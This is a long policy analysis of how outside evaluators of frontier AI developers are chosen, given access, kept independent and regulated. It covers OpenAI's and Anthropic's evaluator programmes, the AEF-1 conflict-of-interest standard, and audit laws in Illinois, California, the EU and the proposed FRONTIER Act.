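Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. OpenAI must approve in advance which models, safety documents and researchers Transluce can have access to. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Engineers who help to fix a model aren't independent judges of whether the fix worked, though Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer.

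OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with a serious concern would therefore have to identify herself to the company before she could explain it to Apollo, and after the dismissals in October she might decide to say nothing.

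A list of approved contacts can leave out the people who know about a problem, even if OpenAI draws it up honestly. If five of 1,000 employees knew about a problem, a random list of 30 names would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time. OpenAI's list won't be random and should include the people who know most about each topic. But if managers haven't discovered a problem, they won't know which employees to list because of it.

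Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or gets a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. For example, if an engineer said her team had ignored hundreds of alerts about a model, Apollo could look for the alerts in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish that it had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

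The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be wrong and a signed statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason. But when Apollo asks for a statement, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard, and managers may be able to guess who said it from a short list of contacts. The rule would be much safer if OpenAI promised not to try to identify or punish the employee.

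OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. It can also redact confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. These are better terms than METR and Redwood had when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring that summer.

### Comparing the programmes

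| The letter's condition | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | METR uses its own money, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic pays, and Accenture sells services based on Claude | OpenAI can redact confidential material, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several viewpoints | METR is the only evaluator in the top tier | Faculty adds experience of how businesses use AI | The four start together and cover different topics |
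| Openness | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Details remained unsettled in September | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions, but can't freely publish what staff say |
| Protection from retaliation | METR's funding doesn't depend on Anthropic | Accenture has other business with Anthropic to lose | Apollo's term is four months, and staying longer would need OpenAI's agreement |
| Employee-level access | Roughly equal, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | More limited than METR's | Selected models, records and staff |

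METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to those in the letter, but Anthropic relies heavily on this one organisation for its deepest scrutiny. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A second organisation with the same access could show whether METR tends to overlook anything.

OpenAI has done better on variety. Three of its four evaluators are not part of Anthropic's announced programme, and they have different specialities. Still, four organisations that each examine a different topic can't easily check one another. If Apollo and METR both studied the same part of a training run and disagreed, readers would learn more about how far to trust each.

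### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Many researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators really seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved co-workers. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

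Some of the critics have disputes with OpenAI. Korbak lost his job there, and the parent company of Mother Jones has sued it. But the facts they rely on come largely from the evaluators' and OpenAI's own announcements.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

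OpenAI is right that no agreed standard exists, and Anthropic had written much the same in September. But by November, OpenAI could have drawn on the letter, the AEF-1 standard and METR's detailed proposal. It also didn't need a standard to understand Altman's pledge, because it knows what access its own employees have. An employee who does risk assessments can ask a colleague a question without clearing the conversation first, so on any ordinary reading the first phase doesn't meet the pledge.

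Mowshowitz still welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit the evaluators. He is more worried that the company linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary and much vaguer commitment that six companies signed in September, and didn't mention what Altman had said. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, it can claim to have kept its word without giving anyone more access.

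The promise to deepen access will be easy to check when Apollo's four months are over. Apollo could publish how many additional employees it asked to interview, how many of them OpenAI approved, and how many statements OpenAI declined to confirm.

### Does working inside a company soften judgement?

Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. The company admits that the comparison isn't perfect. A bank can't choose or remove its examiners, and the law lets them demand documents. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic agreed to it. But METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners generally keep theirs confidential.

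Even examiners with legal powers can become too deferential. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed, which supervises many of America's largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with Fed staff, some of whom thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks and had been slow to look for problems or follow them up. Beim also found that the search for consensus inside the Fed had weakened findings.

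In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made while she was a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. In some of them, her colleagues have doubts about one of the bank's deals but hesitate to press the bank hard about it. The Fed had fired her in 2012. She said this was because she refused to change a critical finding. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

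Beim's interviews and Segarra's recordings come from a single institution, and neither includes a comparison between resident and visiting examiners. The examiners might have been just as timid if they had worked from the Fed's own building. Beim's findings about consensus suggest that the examiners' own employer was part of the problem, so how evaluators are managed matters as well as where they work.

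Close supervision also seems to do some good. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that weren't among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, but didn't grow more slowly. This is evidence about the amount of supervision rather than where the examiners sit, but extra attention is a large part of what embedded evaluation offers.

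A resident evaluator could therefore be more lenient toward the company than a visitor and still tell the public more. Suppose a company has ten serious safety problems. A visitor finds three and reports them all, while a resident finds eight but grows too sympathetic to mention two of them, and so reports six. The resident would have to omit more than five of the eight to report fewer problems than the visitor. But this count would be misleading if the two omitted problems were the worst ones. Readers might also trust the resident's report too much, assuming that someone with employee-level access had told them everything important.

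Bank regulators usually rotate examiners before they get too comfortable. Rotation is harder with six METR researchers, who need time to learn Anthropic's systems and have few possible replacements. Instead, a colleague who has never worked in the office could challenge their draft and ask, for example, why a result that worried them in the first month seemed minor by the third.

According to Clubic, Anthropic's secrecy rules prevent even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's material. This protects trade secrets, but it leaves the six embedded evaluators talking mostly to one another and to the people they are assessing. Anthropic could let one or two METR employees who work outside its offices read the full evidence under the same confidentiality agreement. This would slightly raise the risk of a leak, but the team would have to defend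 its conclusions to someone who isn't in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

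## Do conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators catch the real conflicts?

An evaluator who works inside a developer may hope for a permanent job there, or have a brother who owns its shares. A contract between the developer and the evaluator's organisation can't prevent these conflicts, so evaluation organisations also need conflict-of-interest rules for their own people. NPR reported in September 2026 that the field had no uniform rules of this kind.

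AEF-1 is the closest thing evaluators have to a set of conflict-of-interest rules. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025 as a standard and checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, and METR's staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). So evaluators helped write the rules that define their own independence. Rules in many professions start this way, since few outsiders know the work well enough to write them, but people who write their own rules have an interest in being able to meet them.

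### AEF-1 and its checklist

After Joe Bak-Coleman published his map of the field's ties, people involved in the forum wrote to him to point out AEF-1. He responded on 3 December 2026 with a second essay, quoting several of the standard's provisions and arguing that they are full of loopholes.

One provision requires that the developer not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer that owned its evaluator would clearly fail. An ordinary fee probably wouldn't count as control, but a fee that the evaluator couldn't survive without might. The forum's September letter is plainer. It bans payment that depends on findings, but it covers only embedded evaluators.

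AEF-1 deals with shares largely through disclosure. If a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose the stake. The standard also addresses shares that a staff member's spouse, equivalent partner or dependant holds directly. Evaluators must also say whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The evaluator must also have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This general duty is broad enough to cover almost any tie, but someone has to think of the tie and decide that it is relevant. The specific questions are much easier to answer and check, so an honest evaluator with a deadline will probably disclose whatever the questions cover and may not think much about the rest.

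### What METR, Apollo and the auditing proposal add

Under METR's policy, a tie counts as a conflict if a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less because of it. This broad test is much like the accountants' informed third party test. The policy goes further than disclosure alone, because METR undertakes to mitigate conflicts where possible and then to disclose any that remain in the report concerned.

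METR has to imagine how an outsider would judge a possible conflict, but its staff know one another and may find a colleague's talks about a job less worrying than a stranger would. METR could reduce this problem by asking someone with no connection to the field to decide unclear cases.

Apollo Research's rule is stricter. Staff with a financial interest must withdraw, so readers don't have to decide how much to discount their work. Apollo's published rules don't mention former jobs, talks about future jobs, or relatives, but Apollo describes them as only some details of an internal policy, which may cover these too.

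Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors in full audits of AI developers hold no direct shares in the company they audit. This is easy to check, and limiting it to direct shares keeps it practical, because anyone with a pension in a broad stock-market fund probably owns a tiny part of Alphabet, and excluding all such people would leave almost nobody. But the rule wouldn't stop a junior colleague with shares from choosing which records the team reads.

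### The loopholes

Bak-Coleman's best point is that the word "simultaneously" leaves out recent or prospective ties. Someone could leave a developer on Friday, start assessing it on Monday and truthfully answer no. So could a consultant whose contract has just ended, or an evaluator with a job offer from the developer. He contrasts this with scientific journals, which usually ask about recent ties as well as current ones. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

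Leaving out job offers is a serious gap, because an offer can easily be worth more than a modest holding of shares. Suppose that an evaluator owns $50,000 of a developer's shares, and that a harsh report would lower their price by 4%. She would lose

0.04 × $50,000 = $2,000.

Her colleague owns no shares but is discussing a job at the developer that pays $300,000 a year more than he earns now. If the harsh report would lower his chance of getting it by ten percentage points, the expected cost to him in the first year alone is

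0.1 × $300,000 = $30,000.

A check of only shares and current employment would reveal her conflict but miss his, which is 15 times as large.

AEF-1's general duty to disclose still applies to the colleague, so the standard doesn't allow him to keep quiet. Bak-Coleman limits his criticism to the checklist. His opening example is an invented evaluator whose sister, father and job offer create conflicts of interest, and he writes that no "specific prompt" in the checklist would catch them. That criticism holds, but an evaluator who relied on the gap to hide a job offer would still be breaking the standard on any sensible reading.

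His other objections vary in strength. In the same example, the evaluator gives his shares to his sister, whom the question about relatives doesn't cover because she is neither his spouse nor his dependant. Adding siblings and parents to the question would close most of this gap.

He also objects that AEF-1's rule on control covers only the developer under assessment. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, for instance, without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held in it. The forum's September letter partly closes this gap for embedded evaluators, because its ban on ownership or governance applies to any AI developer, but a competitor could still hold a minority stake.

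Donors' conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator can ask a large donor about its investments but may have no way to check the answer, and a pooled fund may not know what all its contributors own. A reasonable rule would apply only to donors who provide a substantial share of the evaluator's income, say more than 5%, and would require the evaluator to name any who refuse to answer.

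He is right that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hopes of future access, but neither could a better checklist. Nearly every evaluator wants the developer to invite it back, so nearly all would tick the same box. Experts who spoke to Reuters also criticised companies for choosing their own reviewers. As long as companies do so, readers will learn little from disclosure of this conflict that they couldn't have guessed.

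Bak-Coleman thinks the forum could have avoided much of this by learning from other fields. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI. The document is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy that many medical journals follow is about one page.

### Ties at METR, Transluce and Goodfire

In the most striking of his cases, which METR disclosed itself, one of the evaluators assessing how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up was in talks with the company about a job at the time. METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its researchers analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid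 slowdown calls*.

Bak-Coleman found this conflict in METR's own disclosures, in a report that also recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The "No" was accurate because the question doesn't cover discussions about a job. The question missed a serious conflict, which supports his complaint about it, but METR's disclosure also shows that an evaluator can use AEF-1 and still disclose more than the question requires.

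The disclosure doesn't show that the job talks changed anything in the report. It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. Investors about to buy its shares might have been pleased to read that its research was accelerating, while regulators might have been alarmed. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he and METR had access to much of the same evidence. To judge how much the conflict mattered, a reader would need to know when the talks began, which parts of the work this evaluator did, and whether a colleague repeated those parts.

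Bak-Coleman reports that a researcher credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report for work on evaluations and infrastructure had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies assessed. He found no mention of the researcher's former job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. This is stronger evidence of a gap than the job talks, because someone relying on the checklist would not have learned about the tie.

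The researcher's past employment at OpenAI is weak evidence of bias. Someone who built tools for assessing four companies may have had little say in what METR concluded about OpenAI. Past employment also doesn't show whether the researcher still owned OpenAI shares, which METR could have stated in one line, or whether they left as an admirer or a critic.

Bak-Coleman also mentions a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risk that its models would be too persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card lists the researcher as a contributor. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. The risk of reviewing one's own work seems small here, since persuasion and mental health are different subjects, but readers should still be able to weigh it.

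The remaining case concerns a company's shares rather than a person's career. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the two companies' announcements establish the investment and the agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still owns the stake. If it does, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would allow it to continue the assessment.

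Goodfire is partly owned by Anthropic, so it might be expected to be hard on OpenAI, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire, which Mowshowitz mentions, would give Goodfire's owners a reason to want good relations with OpenAI. These interests point in opposite directions, so nobody can correct for them by assuming that Goodfire's findings are slightly too harsh or too kind. Goodfire could help by publishing the size of Anthropic's stake and any rights attached to it, such as a board seat or access to information.

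### One evaluator under five rules

We can compare the rules using a hypothetical evaluator, Mara, who is leading an assessment of a developer, Tarn. She left a job at Tarn five months ago, sold her shares, and is now discussing a new job there. Her brother owns Tarn shares, and a large investor in Tarn funds the organisation she works for. The last column shows what would happen if her employer also had to disclose relevant interests from the previous 48 months, as PNAS authors do.

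| Mara's tie | AEF-1 | METR's test | Apollo's published rules | No direct shares for lead auditors | 48-month disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Tarn five months ago | General duty only | Probably a conflict | No rule | Allowed | Disclose |
| Discussing a job at Tarn | General duty only | A conflict | Recusal, if Apollo considers it a financial interest | Allowed | Disclose, if job talks count as an interest |
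| Brother owns Tarn shares | General duty only | Probably a conflict | Recusal, if Apollo treats his interest as hers | Allowed | Depends on which relatives count |
| Employer's funder has invested in Tarn | General duty only | Probably a conflict | No rule on a developer's investors | Allowed | Depends on whether funders count |

Mara could truthfully answer no to AEF-1's employment question. If her employer then forgot about the general duty, readers wouldn't learn about any of the four ties. The rule on shares wouldn't affect her, which is reasonable given its much narrower purpose. But her case shows that an evaluator can't safely advertise someone as free of conflicts just because she owns no stock.

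METR's test does best because it works even if nobody foresaw Mara's circumstances, and it lets her employer consider her ties together. A manager who considered them one at a time might decide that five months is long enough, that job talks often come to nothing, that brothers live their own lives and that the investor has never interfered. Someone who heard all four facts at once would probably not want Mara to lead the assessment.

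But the test relies on the information that staff provide. Mara may not think to mention her brother unless a form includes a question about siblings. A good policy would therefore combine METR's test with a list of specific questions, and a 48-month look-back would be easy to add to that list.

### Disclosure, recusal, waiting and selling

After finding a conflict, Mara's employer still has to decide what to do about it. Disclosure is the mildest option. It excludes nobody and lets readers be more sceptical of the parts of a report that a conflicted person wrote, but Mara would still want the job at Tarn just as much.

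Vague disclosure achieves even less. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise a United Nations panel of AI experts for naming its funders without disclosing the amounts, the conditions or the members' own interests. They write that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence," but add that these omissions aren't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In its account of its funding, METR also names many of its donors but doesn't list what each one gave. Those amounts would let readers see which donors METR could afford to lose.

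Recusal is the best answer when an evaluator is in active job talks with the developer being evaluated. The evaluator can work on another developer in the meantime, so the field loses very little. A small team can lose a lot, though. If one of the six METR employees inside Anthropic had to withdraw, the team would lose a sixth of its members and all that person's knowledge of the company's systems.

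A strict rule could also let the developer remove its toughest evaluator by offering her a job. An evaluator who reports a recruiter's approach and turns it down should therefore not have to recuse herself. Better still, the developer could agree not to recruit from the team until some months after the final report.

Partial recusal would preserve some of the knowledge that full recusal loses. American heart specialists use a version of it when they write treatment guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one in the guideline can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Mara could similarly explain to her colleagues how Tarn stores its test results without helping to decide whether Tarn is safe. This works less well if she is the only person who understands the evidence, because her explanation will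 then largely determine the conclusion.

A waiting period gives loyalties and grudges time to fade, and it prevents people from assessing work they have just finished. How many experts it excludes depends on its length and on which employers count. Suppose 40 people can judge a certain kind of biology test. A four-year wait would exclude 16 of them if it covered work for any AI developer, but only five if it covered just Tarn. A one-year wait covering just Tarn would exclude two.

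- A four-year ban on former staff of any developer leaves 24 people.
- A four-year ban on Tarn's former staff leaves 35.
- A one-year ban on Tarn's former staff leaves 38.

These numbers are invented, but the broadest ban could do a lot of damage in a field this small. In December 2026, a 48-month ban would reach back almost to the launch of ChatGPT and rule out nearly everyone who has worked at a developer since then. PNAS uses its 48-month period to decide what authors must disclose, and it would be sensible to use it the same way for evaluators. A one-year ban based on ties to the company under assessment would deal with the most recent ties and exclude far fewer people.

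Waiting periods can also apply after an assessment. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) worry about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have assessed, as regulators sometimes do. If Mara couldn't join Tarn until a year after her report, she would have less reason to please it now. But developers pay well, and some good researchers might not become evaluators if that ruled out a future employer. The evaluating organization could offer higher pay, or apply the rule only to people who write conclusions.

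Experts who own shares in an AI developer can sell them to remove that financial interest and still work as evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and used to work at OpenAI, has written that she sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. These former employees could stay out of assessments of the company until they can sell. Giving shares to a relative instead of selling them would do little to remove the conflict.

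Barnes's experience also shows why evaluators should ask about more than money. When she left OpenAI, she signed the release that barred departing staff from disparaging the company. She says she assumed at the time that a strict reading was too absurd to be the intended one, and that later legal advice suggests the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable. A promise like this affects what an evaluator feels free to publish, and selling all their shares would not end it. Evaluators should therefore ask new staff about any agreement that limits what they may say about a developer, and ask the developer to cancel it in writing.

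Mara's employer can deal with her four ties without using the harshest remedy for each. It should disclose them all, including the size of the investor's grant. It should also replace her as leader of the assessment, because she left Tarn so recently, and let her choose between continuing the job talks and staying on the assessment. Her brother can keep his shares as long as she doesn't write the conclusions. If she drops the job talks, she can still tell her colleagues where Tarn keeps its records and which engineers to ask about them.

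## What could law and public bodies add?

Mara's employer can follow all these rules and still never assess Tarn, because Tarn decides whom to admit. Only a law can take that decision away from a developer. In the summer of 2026, Illinois and California passed three laws on AI audits, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill. The EU already had rules. These measures set standards for evaluators, and Illinois made audits compulsory, but developers mostly still choose, pay and admit their evaluators, and edit what they write.

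### Yearly audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It makes Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The earlier laws in California and New York do not require them (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audit requirement applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

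From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it has. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. But the company writes the framework itself, and the auditor checks only whether the company followed it, so a company that promised one weak test and carried it out could pass.

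The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a firm like Accenture, which sells services based on a developer's products. The company can still legally replace an auditor the next year for writing a harsh report.

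Illinois does more about access by giving auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. A developer can't simply refuse them access, as it can with METR. But it may require auditors to read documents on its premises, and it may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or provide a quick way to settle disputes about which documents are necessary.

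The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials also get the redacted version. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to hold some, but it doesn't require companies to hand them over. Officials may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a failure. Requiring companies to send the full report to the attorney general would solve this with little added burden.

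The fines are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and 0.005% for a company that earns $20 billion. A large developer will probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fines.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate auditors instead of developers. One creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of a company's compliance with California's AI laws without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

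Its conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors can't assess their own earlier work, and they can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while auditing it. Former employees can't audit a company within 12 months of leaving if their job there involved the subject of the audit. If Mara were doing such an audit, she would have to end her job talks, and might have to leave the team anyway because she left Tarn only five months ago. No specific rule covers her brother's shares or her employer's funder, but auditors must turn down an audit if they have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

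An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Lawmakers dropped this, so an auditor who hopes for a job at the company can ask for one as soon as the audit ends. The final law also lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

The auditor gives the report to the company, and this law doesn't require the company to publish it. The report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access, but outsiders may never read about them.

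The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Its representative told a committee that the register was premature because nobody had objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. This is a fair criticism of a register on its own, since it lists auditors without showing which are good. The second law, SB 813, partly addresses this. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organisations with conflicts of interest, and the organisations must report relevant funding changes every year. They can charge the companies they assess, but no company has to hire one.

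An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to have their models certified. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. This removes the incentive to look for a lenient certifier, but also much of the incentive to have an audit.

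Further laws may require audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California was building infrastructure for later audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### "Appropriate" access in the EU

The EU AI Act gives a public body more power over evaluations than any of these state laws does. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and can require the developer to provide access to the model, including its source code. It may do this when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

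These powers are for investigations. For routine tests, the developer still chooses the evaluator, and the standards for access come from a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but it describes appropriate access only as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, so evaluators can't tell from it what access to expect.

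Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each of these three standards.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Question it, read its reasoning and switch off its filters | Basic facts about training data and internal tests, and how the safeguards work | Minor updates and low-risk models |
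| AL2, state of the art | Also train it further and see the probability of each possible next word | Also how the company ran its own tests | Models that are much more capable than earlier ones |
| AL3, more innovative | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also a detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | Cases where the release depends on the result |

The difference between the first two levels can be large. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question it should always answer "no" to. An evaluator with AL1 would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the wrong answer at least once. An evaluator with AL2 could read the probability after asking once.

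Deeper access also makes leaks more dangerous. Those same probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can use many of the deeper tools through the developer's servers, so the model never leaves them. Companies can also give evaluators temporary accounts, limit each person to the information they need, and record which files they open. Other industries already use such measures, and Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is feasible for developers.

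Evaluators have often had much less time than the code expects. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues admit that longer tests take up staff time and can delay a release, and that the model may change during the 20 days. A company could partly solve this by giving evaluators an early version and then a few days with the final one.

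A bigger weakness is that the levels depend partly on what developers already do. If all developers gave evaluators less access, the standard for "best practice" could fall too. The Commission could prevent this by making AL2 the fixed minimum for any model with a big jump in abilities. Even then, the levels would cover only access, so a developer could offer the deepest access to an evaluator it had picked because it expected a favorable report.

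### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). However, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in July 2026, which was still in committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

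The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. If a developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, a licensed organisation would also assess whether its safeguards are adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company couldn't pass just by following a weak framework.

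The Commerce Department would license these organisations. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the department would set rules on disclosing their funding. The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

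An evaluator would therefore have something to lose by being too lenient. Suppose that a lenient report raises an evaluator's chance of keeping a $5 million contract by 20 percentage points, an expected gain of $1 million. Its licence is worth $20 million over several years. If the lenient report also raises its chance of losing the licence by ten points, the expected cost is $2 million, and the evaluator does better to report honestly. But if such failures rarely come to light and the chance rises by only two points, the expected cost is $400,000 and leniency is still profitable. The rule therefore depends on good incident reporting, which the bill also covers.

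The sponsors also want one national standard to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have blocked state laws about AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed that draft. A single standard would spare companies several similar audits. Illinois has a better way to do this, which is to let developers comply through federal rules only if those rules require equivalent or stricter audits. But Congress could override that condition and leave the country with less oversight than Illinois has now.

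The White House has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Each company can still choose its auditor, set the fee, decide what the auditor sees and control what the public reads. A company could also ignore the accord, though breaking such a public promise might embarrass it.

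| | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who admits? | Who edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The law gives a right to necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | The developer, for listed reasons |
| California AB 1405 | The client | The client | No right of access | The client receives the report and needn't publish it |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may pay | No right of access | No rule on publishing assessments |
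| EU code, routine tests | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer, which should give "appropriate" access | The developer reports to the EU |
| EU AI Act, investigations | The Commission | The Commission | The developer must give access | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer picks its yearly auditor, and Commerce licenses assessors of the largest developers | The developer may pay its yearly auditor | Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments | Commerce could set rules for redactions |
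| White House Accord | The company | The company | The company | The company |

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to an agency that writes technical standards. Taxpayers fund both, so they don't need developers' fees. But no statute lets either demand access to a model, so they rely on companies to grant it voluntarily.

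Companies have sometimes agreed to extensive access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of their safeguards and told them about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. But the British institute was one of the evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute that publishes a result embarrassing to a company has the same reason as a non-profit to worry about not being invited back, even though its budget is safe.

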